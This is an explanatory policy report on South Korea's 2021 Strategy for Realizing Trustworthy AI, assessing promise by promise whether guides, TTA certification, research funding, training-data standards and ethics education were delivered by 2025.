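# Did South Korea deliver its 2021 Strategy for Realizing Trustworthy AI by 2025?

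## What the 2021 strategy promised, and what counts as delivery

South Korean ministries, led by the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), published the Strategy for Realizing Trustworthy AI on 13 May 2021. By 2025, the government was to write guides for developers, work out a way to check AI products, introduce a certificate, draw up rules for high-risk systems, fund research, improve training data and teach ethics. Korea had no general AI law at the time. The government promulgated one, the AI Basic Act, in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

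The strategy's full text is *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능을 위한 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), credited to 관계부처 합동 ("the ministries concerned, jointly"). MSIT presented it to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, as Cha reported in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'*. A different MSIT plan, which began in 2023, has almost the same name in English but another title in Korean. The OECD describes that plan in *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its database of national policies.

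### Why the plan appeared

Iruda, also spelled Lee Luda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The startup ScatterLab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Users soon complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. ScatterLab announced on 11 January 2021 that it was suspending the service. This was 19 days after the launch, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*.

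The scandal also involved personal data. ScatterLab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion lines of conversation from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. It had collected them from some 600,000 users of two of its other apps and had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses. It had also loaded about 100 million lines written by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its answers. On 28 April 2021 the privacy regulator found eight violations of the data protection law and imposed 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in fines and penalties, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The strategy came out fifteen days later. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs in a civil case up to 400,000 won each, a judgment under appeal according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v.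 Scatter Lab*.

The plan was more than a reaction to Iruda, though. On 23 December 2020, the day Iruda went live according to DW, MSIT presented national AI ethics standards with three principles (human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements. The ministry already intended to follow them with checklists and ethics education, according to Han, in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*, and the strategy includes both. The standards were not binding, and neither is the successor set that MSIT announced in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

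In *A Tough Balancing Act*, Park, Cho and Lim (2024) describe the Korean approach of those years as "promote-first, regulate-later". They say the scandal led the government to put more weight on trustworthy AI while still preferring self-regulation, and the strategy supports their account.

The third influence was the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It sorted systems into four levels of risk and required providers of high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale. The Korean ministries cited the proposal repeatedly, especially when discussing high-risk AI and a possible state certificate.

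### Three strategies, ten tasks, 25 lines

Trustworthiness, as 관계부처 합동 defined it, is a standard of value for dealing with the risks and technical limits of AI and for preventing side effects as its use spreads. Some English accounts translate the Korean word as "reliability". The ministries put five main properties under it:

- Safety: what a system does on the strength of an AI's judgement does not harm people or their surroundings.
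- Explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or can at least reconstruct them when something has gone wrong.
- Transparency: users can know about and inspect the workings of the AI and its components.
- Robustness: performance stays at the intended level under outside interference and in extreme conditions.
- Fairness: the AI does not reach conclusions that discriminate against particular groups.

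Privacy is not among the five, though the ministries mentioned it and sustainability as further elements under discussion. The omission is a little surprising so soon after a privacy scandal, although the ministries did want the guide for developers to cover personal data.

The plan groups ten tasks under three strategies. The first, on technology, covers a trust system for products and services, support for companies, and research. The second, on institutions, covers training data, high-risk AI, impact assessment, and legal reform. The third, on ethics, covers education, checklists, and a platform for public debate.

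A schedule at the end of the document breaks the ten tasks into 25 lines from 2021 to 2025. The table below condenses it. A specific year appears only where the strategy's wording sets one, and "by 2025" marks lines whose only date is the end of the schedule.

| Item | Promised action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Development guide | Set requirements and publish; adapt by field | by 2025 |
| 2. Verification system | Set items and levels; apply by field | by 2025 |
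| 3. Voluntary certification | Study; pilot; extend to other fields | by 2025 |
| 4. Government certification in high-risk fields | Consider; later stages: pilot, wider use | by 2025 |
| 5. Voluntary disclosure by companies | Plan; pilot; put into operation | by 2025 |
| 6. Support for companies | Build a verification platform; offer consulting | by 2025 |
| 7. Public purchasing preferences | Consider; later stages: reform, operation | by 2025 |
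| 8. Research on explainable AI | Run a new programme | 2022–26 |
| 9. Research on fair AI | Run a new programme | 2022–26 |
| 10. Research on robust AI | Run a new programme; continue an older project | 2022–26; older project to 2027 |
| 11. Standards for training data | Develop requirements and indicators; spread them | by 2025 |
| 12. Public training data ("Data Dam") | Apply trust guidelines at every stage of production | by 2025 |
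| 13. Category of high-risk AI | Study; draft; adopt | by 2025 |
| 14. User protection in high-risk AI | Study; draft; adopt | by 2025 |
| 15. AI impact assessment | Develop indicators; pilot in public services; extend to private ones | by 2025 |
| 16. Survey of industry and technology | Survey AI use; compare Korean and foreign schemes | by 2025 |
| 17. Guideline on managing algorithms | Study; draft; consult | from second half of 2021 |
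| 18. Rules on platform algorithms | Introduce bills; write subordinate rules | first half of 2021 |
| 19. Criteria for disclosing algorithms | Study; draft; consult | second half of 2021 |
| 20. Technical standards for high-risk fields | Study; draft; consult | 2022 |
| 21. Framework for ethics education | Develop; consult | by 2025 |
| 22. Ethics curricula | Develop and use, by audience | school content from 2025 |
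| 23. Ethics checklists | Develop; pilot; refine | developers 2021; providers and users 2022 |
| 24. AI ethics forum | Pilot; set up an expert group | by 2025 |
| 25. Platform for citizens' opinions | Build; operate | by 2025 |

The four legal lines, 17 to 20, come from a roadmap of 30 legal tasks that the government drew up in December 2020. For three of them, the schedule goes only as far as a draft and a consultation, while the main text refers to issuing the guideline, the criteria and the standards. The main text is the better measure because a draft that nobody adopts gives companies nothing to follow.

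### From guide to certificate

Lines 1 to 3 are consecutive steps. A developer first builds a product using the guide, which turns general principles into technical and ethical requirements. One safety requirement, for instance, is to define in advance what makes up for a wrong judgement by the system. For verification, either the company or a third party checks the finished product against the guide, using set procedures, items and methods. The examples in the 2021 strategy include checking whether the developer has fixed an operating mode for each accident scenario, testing with randomly combined data, and testing rare situations in which a failure would be dangerous. Finally, certification confirms that the developer followed the guide and that the product passed verification.

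How much a product has to pass depends on its purpose and on how severe and how frequent the possible harm is. The ministries illustrated this with a chatbot, as a low-risk product, and a self-driving car, as a high-risk one. They listed five safety items:

- redundant input data
- a mechanism for comparing inputs
- the exclusion of abnormal data from learning
- real-time comparison with normal scenarios
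- real-time learning and risk avoidance in unforeseen scenarios

The car needs all five, while the chatbot needs only the exclusion of abnormal data. The example of low risk was therefore a chatbot, the kind of product that had just caused a national scandal. The comparison covers only safety, and Iruda's failings were in fairness and privacy, so the choice is less careless than it looks. For the certificate, the ministries wanted to begin with chatbots and smart speakers because people used them widely and ethical problems were likely.

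### To produce, to pilot, to consider

The 25 lines commit the government to different degrees. In some, the ministries promised to produce a guide, a verification system, checklists or an education framework. In others, they promised to run a pilot first. Impact assessment, for example, was to start in public services such as intelligent transport and automated administration. In a few, they promised only to consider a measure, using the Korean word *geomto* (examination or review), which leaves the outcome open.

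The strategy promised to produce and pilot a voluntary certification scheme. The ministries said they were leaving it to private associations because the market was young, products differed greatly, and companies such as Kakao and Naver were already writing their own principles. The chart of responsibilities assigns the work to an industry association and to the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the Korean standards and testing body, which now runs the CAT certificate.

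The strategy promised only to consider a state-run certification scheme for fields such as medicine and transport, where a failure can kill people. It said the question needed careful study in light of global policy, the state of Korean industry and the regulation of higher-risk AI. It also promised only to consider giving certified products priority in public purchasing, allowing agencies to buy them without competitive tender, and making certification a condition for taking part in public projects.

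The schedule makes this somewhat less clear. The headings for government certification and for purchasing both include the word "consider", but the stages under them extend to a pilot for certification and a working scheme for purchasing. A strict reader could therefore hold the government to piloting the state certificate by 2025. The more natural reading is that the later stages depend on a favourable review. Otherwise the word "consider" and the conditions in the main text would serve no purpose.

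For high-risk AI, the ministries planned to define the category and require providers to tell users, before the service begins, that it relies on such AI. They committed only to reviewing three further rights in the medium and long term: to refuse the service, to have the result explained and to object to it. Cha reported on the day of publication that users "will be able to" do all three, which is much more than the ministries had promised.

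### The test of delivery

A promise counts as delivered by the end of 2025 if, by 31 December 2025, the government had done as much as the ministries promised. A promised guide must have been published, and a promised pilot must have taken place. A promise to consider something requires only a completed study or a recorded decision, even a decision against it. If the government missed an earlier deadline set in the strategy but finished before 2026, the promise still counts as delivered, with the delay noted. A promise counts as delivered late if the government fulfilled it only in 2026.

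A promise counts as "delivered in changed form" if a different instrument, such as a statute in place of a guideline, does what the ministries described. This verdict requires some judgement, and covering the same subject is not enough. A promise counts as "not delivered" only if there is positive evidence that the promised item does not exist or that the government dropped it. If there is no evidence either way, the verdict is "no public record found". The distinction between these last two verdicts matters most when the ministries promised only to consider a proposal, because a ministry can review a proposal internally, decide against it and publish nothing.

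The strategy also included ranking targets. Cha reported that by 2025 Korea was to rank fifth in the world in responsible use of AI, tenth as a trustworthy society and third as a safe cyber nation. The consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked it 21st of 34 countries for responsible use in 2020. Rankings also depend on how other countries perform and how the compiler measures them, so they are poor evidence of whether the ministries did what they had listed.

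The strategy's research programmes need a separate test because they run past 2025. The new programmes on explainable and fair AI run from 2022 to 2026, with budgets of 45 billion and 20 billion won respectively. The robustness programme has the same term, but its budget was still being planned. An older robustness project, on automatically detecting security weaknesses in AI models, runs to 2027. These programmes should not count as failures for being unfinished in December 2025. A fair test is whether they had started by then, received their funding and produced any results. The strategy's schedule stops at 2025 and puts a stage of application and demonstration at the end of each research line. However, the programme terms are the more specific commitment, and a demonstration stage can begin in one year and end in the next.

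## Development guides, verification and the TTA certificate

The 2021 strategy set out a guide, then a verification procedure, then a certificate. A technical standard was added in 2023, so Korean companies have four instruments with much the same content but quite different force.

| Instrument | What a company gets | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Requirements to follow in whole or in part | 2022 |
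| Verification | A check of one product against set items | Self-check in 2022; outside review by November 2024 |
| Standard | A fixed list of requirements, all of which it must meet to claim conformity | 6 December 2023 |
| Certificate | A mark from TTA after passing its review | Planned for November 2023; in use by November 2024 |

### The guides

MSIT and TTA (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회) wrote the first guide, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022). Its title marks it as a draft, and it covers the technology only up to November 2021, six months after the strategy. The two bodies thought that existing principles for trustworthy AI were too abstract to use at work and that small companies lacked the staff to turn them into tests, so they wanted a checklist that developers could use without adapting it.

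The development guide applies four values from the national ethics standards (respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency) to five stages of a system's life, from planning to monitoring. The result is 14 requirements and 59 verification items. The introduction mentions 16 requirements, probably a leftover from an earlier version. Each requirement has questions with boxes for yes, no and not applicable. Developers fill these in themselves and may skip whatever does not suit their product.

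The general edition of 2023 has 15 requirements and 67 items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) lists them all in English. Two requirements were new: a governance structure for AI inside the company, and a plan for testing trustworthiness. The 2023 edition also dropped a 2022 requirement that developers attach a confidence value to outputs that needed one and decide what to do when confidence was low. A trace of this remains in an item on human intervention in decisions with serious effects and high uncertainty.

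MSIT and TTA also issued three sector guides in 2022 and three more in 2023, according to *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* by the law firm Shin & Kim (2023). Line 1 of the strategy's schedule therefore counts as delivered well before 2025.

The guides have a gap on personal data, though. The 2022 edition includes it among several risks to consider at the planning stage. None of the 67 items from 2023, in their English wording, covers consent or the handling of personal data. The closest is whether the dataset comes from a trustworthy source, and ScatterLab, which took Iruda's messages from its own apps, could have answered yes. MSIT and TTA may have left the subject to a separate Korean self-checklist on AI and personal data, published in May 2021, which they consulted for the 2022 guide.

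### How the guide compares with the American framework

The English list comes from a comparison that NIST published in December 2024. It sets the 67 items beside the 72 subcategories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Of the 67 items, 63 have at least one American counterpart. The four without one are practical engineering matters:

- plotting the distribution of the training data to find errors
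- collecting data with different kinds of device
- checking whether developers removed too many features before training
- looking for bias in the user interface

The TTA guide has no items for several management tasks in the NIST framework, such as setting an organisation's risk tolerance, keeping an inventory of its AI systems and retiring a system safely. The guide suits a team building one product, but an organisation responsible for many would be better served by the NIST framework.

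Links between the two can also be loose. The framework's subcategory on privacy risk, MEASURE 2.10, corresponds to only two TTA items. Both are about fairness rather than privacy, as they concern "protected attributes", meaning characteristics such as sex or race whose use can lead to discrimination. Following the guide therefore gives a Korean company a head start with an American customer, but does not show that the company has covered the whole framework.

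### A standard that binds only those who claim it

The standard of 6 December 2023 was Korea's first group standard on AI trustworthiness. Industry bodies that qualify under a ministerial ordinance set group standards, whereas the state sets national standards. They set them for specialised fields, to protect the public and consumers or for the convenience of their members.

The standard's 15 requirements are those of the 2023 guide, slightly reworded and reordered. Developers may choose which requirements to follow from the guide, but all 15 are mandatory under the standard, a decision that Shin & Kim trace to the high-risk fields in an AI bill then before the National Assembly. Adopting the standard is voluntary, so the requirements bind only those who claim to meet it.

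The standard also lists twelve attributes of trustworthiness, up from five in the strategy. The twelve now include privacy, although none of the standard's 15 requirements is devoted to it.

MSIT and TTA announced that further standardisation would cover a process for verifying the requirements, and verification items and procedures graded by risk in each field. The graded items and procedures would supply the levels of verification in line 2 of the strategy's schedule. Verification items had existed since 2022, but the levels were still only planned at the end of 2023. The verdict on whether the levels were completed is "no public record found".

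### How a product gets the certificate

CAT, TTA's Certification of AI Trustworthiness, is voluntary. A company submits a model or a service, and TTA evaluates it against a set of requirements and grants the mark if it passes. TTA also offers verification that does not lead to a mark. Since July 2025 it has tested the security of AI models, from design to operation, and given developers a report of the results, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025).

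In October 2023 the government planned to open voluntary certification by private bodies the following month, and to pilot it by December with companies developing high-risk AI, as Daum News' *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023) reported. In November 2024, LLM42, from the startup FortytwoMaru, became the first language model to pass, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*. VentureSquare's *FortiTumaru 'LLM42', AI-MASTER Certification Acquired* dates the award to November 2023, but the scheme was only due to open that month, so the later date is more likely. On either date, Korea had a working voluntary certificate before the end of 2025, so the central promise of line 3 counts as delivered.

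The TTA certificate, CAT, has had at least two versions. Muhayu, a company that makes recruitment software, received CAT 1.0. By July 2026 TTA was awarding CAT 2.0. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun, 2026) reports that the telecoms company KT obtained it for Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a language model with 32 billion parameters. KT already held a certificate for an earlier model in the same series. Its return for another suggests that a certificate covers only one version of a model.

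The award announcements omit the fee, the period of validity, who inside TTA makes the final decision, and the total number of certificates issued. They show at least five certificates by July 2026, two for KT and one each for FortytwoMaru, Muhayu and Gyeonggi Province. Only FortytwoMaru's can be dated with confidence to before the end of 2025. The real number is probably higher, since "first language model" allows for earlier awards to other kinds of product.

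### One requirement, from guide to certificate

Safety is one of the four values behind the guide. In the 2022 edition, part of it became requirement 11, a safe mode. Developers had to say whether the system switches to this mode after an attack, a loss of performance or a social controversy, and whether it reports problems when they occur.

This is requirement 12 in the 2023 edition, and it has six verification items. The developer needs a policy for handling exceptions, a technique to strengthen security, and guidance for users who make foreseeable mistakes. The developer also needs one procedure for reporting ethical problems such as discrimination and another for reporting poor performance. The sixth item is whether the developer has considered human intervention where a decision has serious effects and is highly uncertain. In the group standard, the same requirement is number 13.

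Muhayu's certified product, Monster, is a good test of that sixth item. It is an AI interviewer that talks with job applicants, generates follow-up questions and assesses both their answers and their attitude, according to VentureSquare's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*. A human evaluator receives the results and makes the decision, so Muhayu could answer yes. An examiner would then have to judge whether the evaluator thinks about each case or just accepts the machine's assessment, but the item contains no measure for this. If the examiner is satisfied, the answer counts towards safety, one of the attributes Monster had to satisfy for its certificate.

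Most of the 67 items concern whether the developer has a policy, a technique or a document, and they set no pass mark. For bias in the model, the developer also chooses the indicators. This makes the guide usable for very different products, but two products could satisfy the same item while treating people quite differently.

### One mark for three kinds of review

TTA evaluated LLM42 against 11 requirements, grouped under accountability, safety, transparency and respect for diversity. The 2022 guide has the same four values, which is good evidence that the certificate derives from it. The guides have 14 or 15 requirements, so TTA seems to leave out those that do not apply to a given product.

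The scheme also fits language models poorly. FortytwoMaru promotes LLM42 as less prone to hallucination (false statements that sound plausible) because it combines the model with a search system and a reading-comprehension system. None of the 67 items mentions hallucination. Many of them, such as those on labelled data, outliers and small manipulations of the input, suit classification systems better than systems that generate text. In 2022 the Ministry of Science and ICT and TTA (과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회) also conceded that developers of very large models cannot realistically check all their data, and allowed them to check samples. TTA may have added tests for LLM42 that nobody has described. Without them, the certificate would not cover hallucination, the risk that most worries a buyer of such a model.

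The criteria for Monster took a different form. VentureSquare reported a strict examination of six attributes but listed nine: safety, security, resilience, explainability, bias and fairness, accountability, transparency, stability, and robustness. The most likely explanation is that three pairs (security and resilience, accountability and transparency, stability and robustness) count as one attribute each. Muhayu's chief executive said the award recognised Monster's explainability and safety, but this does not show that Monster picks good employees. The certificate does not cover Prism, Muhayu's other recruitment product, which processes more than 1.2 million written self-introductions a year.

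The third case involves an organisation's AI governance rather than a product. DigitalToday reported that on 15 May 2026 TTA announced a CAT certificate for Gyeonggi Province's AI governance, the first in that category. The governor bears final responsibility, a committee advises, and an AI bureau coordinates the departments that use the systems. TTA examined decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. Its criteria came from ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI.

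Certifying a well-run organisation is worthwhile, and a province that buys dozens of systems may gain more from good governance than from a certificate for any one of them. But a resident who sees the CAT mark could easily think, wrongly, that this certificate means TTA has tested the chatbot or the benefits software.

### Author, standard setter and certifier

TTA wrote the guide and set the standard with the ministry, and it awards the certificate. It has also offered companies consulting on AI trustworthiness, according to Shin & Kim. TTA therefore has reasons to defend its own requirements and to favour clients that followed its advice. Its stake in the business is also growing. DigitalToday reported that TTA reorganised itself for 2026 around AI verification and certification.

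TTA can fairly defend the standard, because its staff do not adopt standards alone. *TTA 인공지능 기반기술 프로젝트그룹 표준화 동향 및 전략*, by 이 and 김, describes a general assembly that meets twice a year to adopt standards and had eight technical committees and 56 project groups under it in October 2025. The standard's terms and concepts follow international standards, and the comparison with NIST's framework gives outsiders another way to check its content.

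Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* that experts must evaluate the risks of AI products and that users must learn the results. Four of the five authors worked in TTA's verification team, so they had a professional interest in this view, but few other Korean bodies had worked on the question for as long.

All this is a weaker defence of individual awards, because committees and general assemblies can improve a requirement without ever looking at how TTA applied it to Monster or LLM42. The award announcements also largely fail to meet the second half of Shin and colleagues' principle, informing users, since they report a pass without scores or findings. Outsiders could judge how demanding the examination is if TTA published a short evaluation summary with each certificate.

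### A crowded market

Korea had an AI certificate before CAT. In July 2020, ten months before the strategy, the Korean Standards Association presented its AI+ certificate to LG CNS, Otek Carrier, Commax and The White Communication, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony*. The association began a partnership with the Norwegian certification group Nemko in June 2025 (Nemko Digital, 2025). Their first joint certificate went to Samsung Electronics in March 2026 for a remote support service that diagnoses faults in appliances, according to Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026). Nemko says the certificate confirms performance, reliability, transparency and governance, which are much the same qualities that CAT covers.

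The industry ministry supports a separate certification scheme aimed at exports. The Korea Testing Laboratory issued the scheme's first certificate in June 2024 to Hyundai AutoEver, for a camera system that detects surface defects (The Asia Business Daily, *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification*). Six accredited laboratories can test products against international standards, and the ministry hopes that foreign certifiers will accept the results without retesting.

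AI-MASTER comes closest to CAT in purpose. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Industry Association developed it with two companies, Suresoft Tech and Selectstar. Automated tools handle more than 60 per cent of its 63 items, which should leave less to an examiner's judgement. LLM42 holds both marks, perhaps because one certificate did not seem enough or because being first to receive each brought publicity.

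Organisations can also choose from two smaller marks. NQA's *AI•SW Safety Certification Service* advertises AISC, a safety certificate for AI and software. *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게* (이, 2026) reports that the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, a public agency, received a mark as an "AI ethics compliant organisation" in October 2026 after it wrote internal rules on checking AI output. Like Gyeonggi's certificate, this mark concerns how an organisation behaves.

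The publicity around these schemes is confusing. The industry ministry presented Hyundai AutoEver's certificate as the country's first for AI, four years after the Korean Standards Association's ceremony. NQA calls AISC a world first. VentureSquare describes CAT as a public scheme and AI-MASTER as the first private one, while Yun describes CAT as private self-regulation. The difference matters because private and state certification are separate items in the strategy. It would be understandable if buyers misunderstood the marks, though none of this proves that they do.

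Uptake is harder to judge without a total number of certificates. The first governance certificate came in May 2026 and the first repeat award within a family of models in July 2026, more than two years after CAT was due to open. These dates suggest that the scheme is small, but they are weak evidence.

TTA opened another certificate, for AI in manufacturing, in August 2026, according to *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026). It grew out of a Ministry of SMEs and Startups project on regional manufacturing data. TTA checks everything from collecting and preparing factory data to building the model and running the finished system, using international standards on data quality, AI testing and manufacturing systems. The strategy had planned to extend voluntary certification to more fields by 2025, and TTA extended it to manufacturing eight months late. A factory's inspection software could now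 qualify for this certificate, CAT and the industry ministry's certificate, each of which has its own tests.

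## Disclosure, company support, research, data and ethics education

Companies have little reason to seek a voluntary certificate unless buyers notice it and prefer certified products. The 2021 strategy therefore also included a public disclosure scheme, a testing platform for small firms and preferences in public purchasing. Like the plans for research, training data and ethics education, these measures could begin without a new AI law.

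The verdict for several of these promises is "unresolved", because the evidence neither confirms nor rules out delivery. This is a weaker finding than "no public record found", which requires a thorough search of Korean records.

### Disclosure, testing and purchasing

The relevant ministries wanted industry associations to run the disclosure scheme. Companies that joined would publish online their spending and activities on trustworthiness, along with their certificates, specialist staff and completed training. In return, the associations would give them a certificate and promote their products. The ministries cited the example of Kakao, which already published changes to its algorithm charter.

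All of this describes a company's effort, with very little about its product. ScatterLab could have reported its spending, staff and courses without revealing that Iruda drew its answers from private messages. Some companies have since announced their CAT certificates in scattered press releases, but these don't let customers compare companies under the same headings, as a disclosure scheme would. The verdict on disclosure is unresolved.

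The ministries planned the testing platform for firms that lacked money or technical staff. It was to extend AI Hub, a state website that supplies training data and computing power and had 294,000 users between 2018 and 2020. Firms would be able to obtain data, train a model, measure it against each property of trustworthiness and test it in realistic conditions in one place. Advisers would help at the design stage, and the ministries promised to consider vouchers to pay for the whole process.

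TTA was offering consulting on trustworthiness by 2023, so the promised advice was delivered. AI Hub also still supplies data. It is unclear whether the online testing platform was delivered. TTA's security tests come closest, but TTA carries them out itself, whereas the ministries described a cloud tool covering every trustworthiness property. A small firm could use such a tool repeatedly during development, when mistakes cost less to fix.

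The ministries promised only to consider giving certified products preference in government purchasing. The AI Basic Act, promulgated in January 2025, included such a preference. Under Article 30, state bodies that intend to use high-impact AI, the act's term for systems that can seriously affect people, must give priority consideration to products that have passed verification or certification. The promise therefore counts as delivered.

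The preference is narrower than the 2021 ideas, though. It covers only high-impact AI, and "priority consideration" neither waives competitive tender nor requires bidders to hold a certificate. It took effect in January 2026, so on a strict reading of the schedule, which expected a working scheme by 2025, the government missed the deadline by a few weeks.

### Research on explainable, fair and robust AI

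South Korea already had 29.5 billion won of research projects on trustworthy AI under way when the strategy was published. The new programmes were meant to extend this work in each field.

| Property | Older project | New programme, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 18.7 billion won, 2017–21: design models that can explain their decisions to developers | 45 billion won: add explanations to existing models and adapt them to the user |
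| Fairness | 5 billion won, 2019–22: define bias in advance for each field, then retrain on all the corrected data | 20 billion won: identify possible bias from written rules, then choose the best way to remove it |
| Robustness | 1.4 billion won, 2018–20: detect attempts to deceive a model | Budget still in planning: resist attacks that combine images, sound, location and other data |

The change in explainability was practical, since a hospital or insurer that already has a working model will not rebuild it to get explanations but might add a component that supplies them. The ministries gave the example of an AI loss adjuster that divides the blame for an accident and writes a report with its reasons. The risk is that an explanation added afterwards can sound convincing without matching how the model reached its result.

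The fairness programme was more ambitious. The ministries imagined a recruitment system that would adjust itself each year as the employer's hiring criteria changed. But a rule against discrimination rarely specifies which rates must be equal between which groups, so somebody has to choose the measure, and that choice often decides whether a system counts as fair.

The strategy illustrated the problem of robustness with a well-known example. An image classifier labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but after a little noise was added, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The new programme was to protect systems such as robots, which combine several kinds of input and so give attackers more ways to attack them.

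The sums for explainability and fairness had passed the government's preliminary feasibility review, so they were more than aspirations. But approval does not prove that the money was spent, or that the programmes started or produced anything. All three remain unresolved.

박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that MSIT planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust. The safety and trust spending is at most 0.3 per cent of the ministry's planned 9.43 trillion won budget. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained the figures from the ministry.

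The comparison is a little unfair because data centres and chips cost far more than researchers. The two programmes with budgets in 2021 were also planned to average only 13 billion won a year combined, so 30 billion won for the whole field would not necessarily be a cut. It is still a small sum for a government that has described trust as a precondition for becoming a leading AI nation.

### Training data

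The evidence on training data is much better because state auditors have examined it. The ministries had promised common standards for all public and private dataset builders, including measurable indicators such as whether the builder had checked copyright and privacy law, whether the raw data were varied enough, and whether the labels were accurate. Fields such as finance and self-driving cars would get their own requirements.

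This work began before the 2021 strategy. In October 2020, MSIT had a draft quality standard for AI data and was already applying it to projects covering 150 types of data, according to Asia Economy's *'Core of Data Dam' Development of AI Data Quality Standard Proposal*.

The ministries also promised to apply trust guidelines at every stage of the Data Dam, the state programme that pays for training data and publishes it on AI Hub. Dataset builders were to define possible problems in advance, collect data lawfully, choose suitable labelling methods and test the data before release. Users could then report errors online, and the builder would have to correct them for a year.

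Some of this happened quickly. In June 2021, MSIT and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which manages the data projects, were releasing 170 types of data, from recorded lectures to pictures of household waste. They released the last 110 only after quality checks and corrections, according to Koo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Opens 110 Additional AI Training Data Types*.

Asia Economy's *Poor Operation of Data Dam... Inefficient Collection and Lack of Control Tower* (2021) reported complaints within months. In October 2021 the lawmaker Hong Seok-jun said that many datasets had not been updated for two or three years and that startups found them practically unusable. He also said that short-term workers with one or two hours of training did the labelling and that no single body coordinated the agencies involved. Those datasets predate the strategy, so only the complaints about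 labelling and coordination bear on its promises.

The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, reached similar conclusions in August 2026. MSIT had spent more than 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). Weak coordination between agencies had led to overlapping projects. The privacy regulator had built a dataset of 1,000 oral images, all similar in subject to part of an MSIT dataset. Some public datasets were difficult or impossible to use for training because of wrong annotations or mismatched files.

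The strategy repeated a target of 1,300 datasets by 2025 from the Digital New Deal, a July 2020 investment programme. Korea had 191 datasets in May 2021, and the auditor counted 908 at the end of 2024. If both counts used the same method, the total grew by about 200 a year. Meeting the target would have required another 392 in 2025, almost double that pace. The government therefore probably missed it, although only a count for the end of 2025 could confirm this.

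Missing the target may not matter much, because a count of datasets is a poor measure of what the money bought. Two agencies that build nearly the same dataset add two to the total, and a dataset with mismatched files adds as much as a good one. Datasets also vary enormously in size. In August 2026, MSIT released 29 datasets containing 1.56 trillion tokens, the small units into which language models divide text (최, 2026, *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*). Those datasets average more than 50 billion tokens each, but the privacy regulator's 1,000 images would also count as one dataset. A numerical target rewards agencies for starting new datasets, when repairing an old one might be more useful.

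Even well-built datasets go out of date. Most of the older ones on AI Hub were for classification and labelling, but companies now want data for systems that generate text or control machines. In May 2026 MSIT set aside 3 billion won to rework 30 of them, adding material such as reasoning steps, according to MLex's *South Korea launches AI-data upcycling project for LLMs, physical AI* (2026). That is 100 million won per dataset, about 6 per cent of the average cost of building one. If the reworked data prove useful, the original spending will look less wasteful, but the project covers only about 3 per cent of the 908 datasets.

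In April 2026, MSIT began the first survey of AI training data across all ministries and public institutions (MLex, 2026). It plans to choose about 100 datasets, improve their quality, remove identifying details and offer them through one national platform. Digital Today reported that each institution manages its own data, so the overall scale is hard to grasp. Without an inventory, an agency planning a new dataset could easily have missed a similar one elsewhere.

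NIA and TTA checked the 29 datasets of August 2026 for quality, personal data and harmful content, and left out material with licence restrictions. These checks are close to what the ministries described in 2021. The data came from five teams building Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products run on. SK Telecom's contribution included about 10,000 examples for testing whether a model respects Korean law and social values.

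The standards and the guidelines each count as partly delivered by the end of 2025. A draft standard existed and MSIT was checking data before release, but the auditor still told the ministry to strengthen common quality standards and told NIA to improve maintenance after projects end, when builders were supposed to correct errors. The audit period begins four years before the strategy, so some of the faulty data may predate it.

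### Ethics education, checklists and public debate

The ministries wanted a national framework for ethics education and separate courses for citizens, developers and schoolchildren. Developers would practise on a system of their own by identifying the people it affects, setting it a new goal that reflects those people's values, choosing suitable data and examining the social effects. From 2025, schools were to teach the social effects of AI within existing subjects, mainly practical arts in primary schools and informatics in secondary schools. The ministries left separate courses and textbooks to regional education offices and schools, so the lack of a national textbook would not break the promise.

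The case for this education rested partly on a survey in which only 55 of 456 citizens said they would entrust an important personal decision to AI. The ministries took this as a sign of low trust and wanted to increase public acceptance. But caution may have been a sensible response to the systems of 2020, and good ethics teaching could make people more cautious, so acceptance would be the wrong measure of whether the courses worked.

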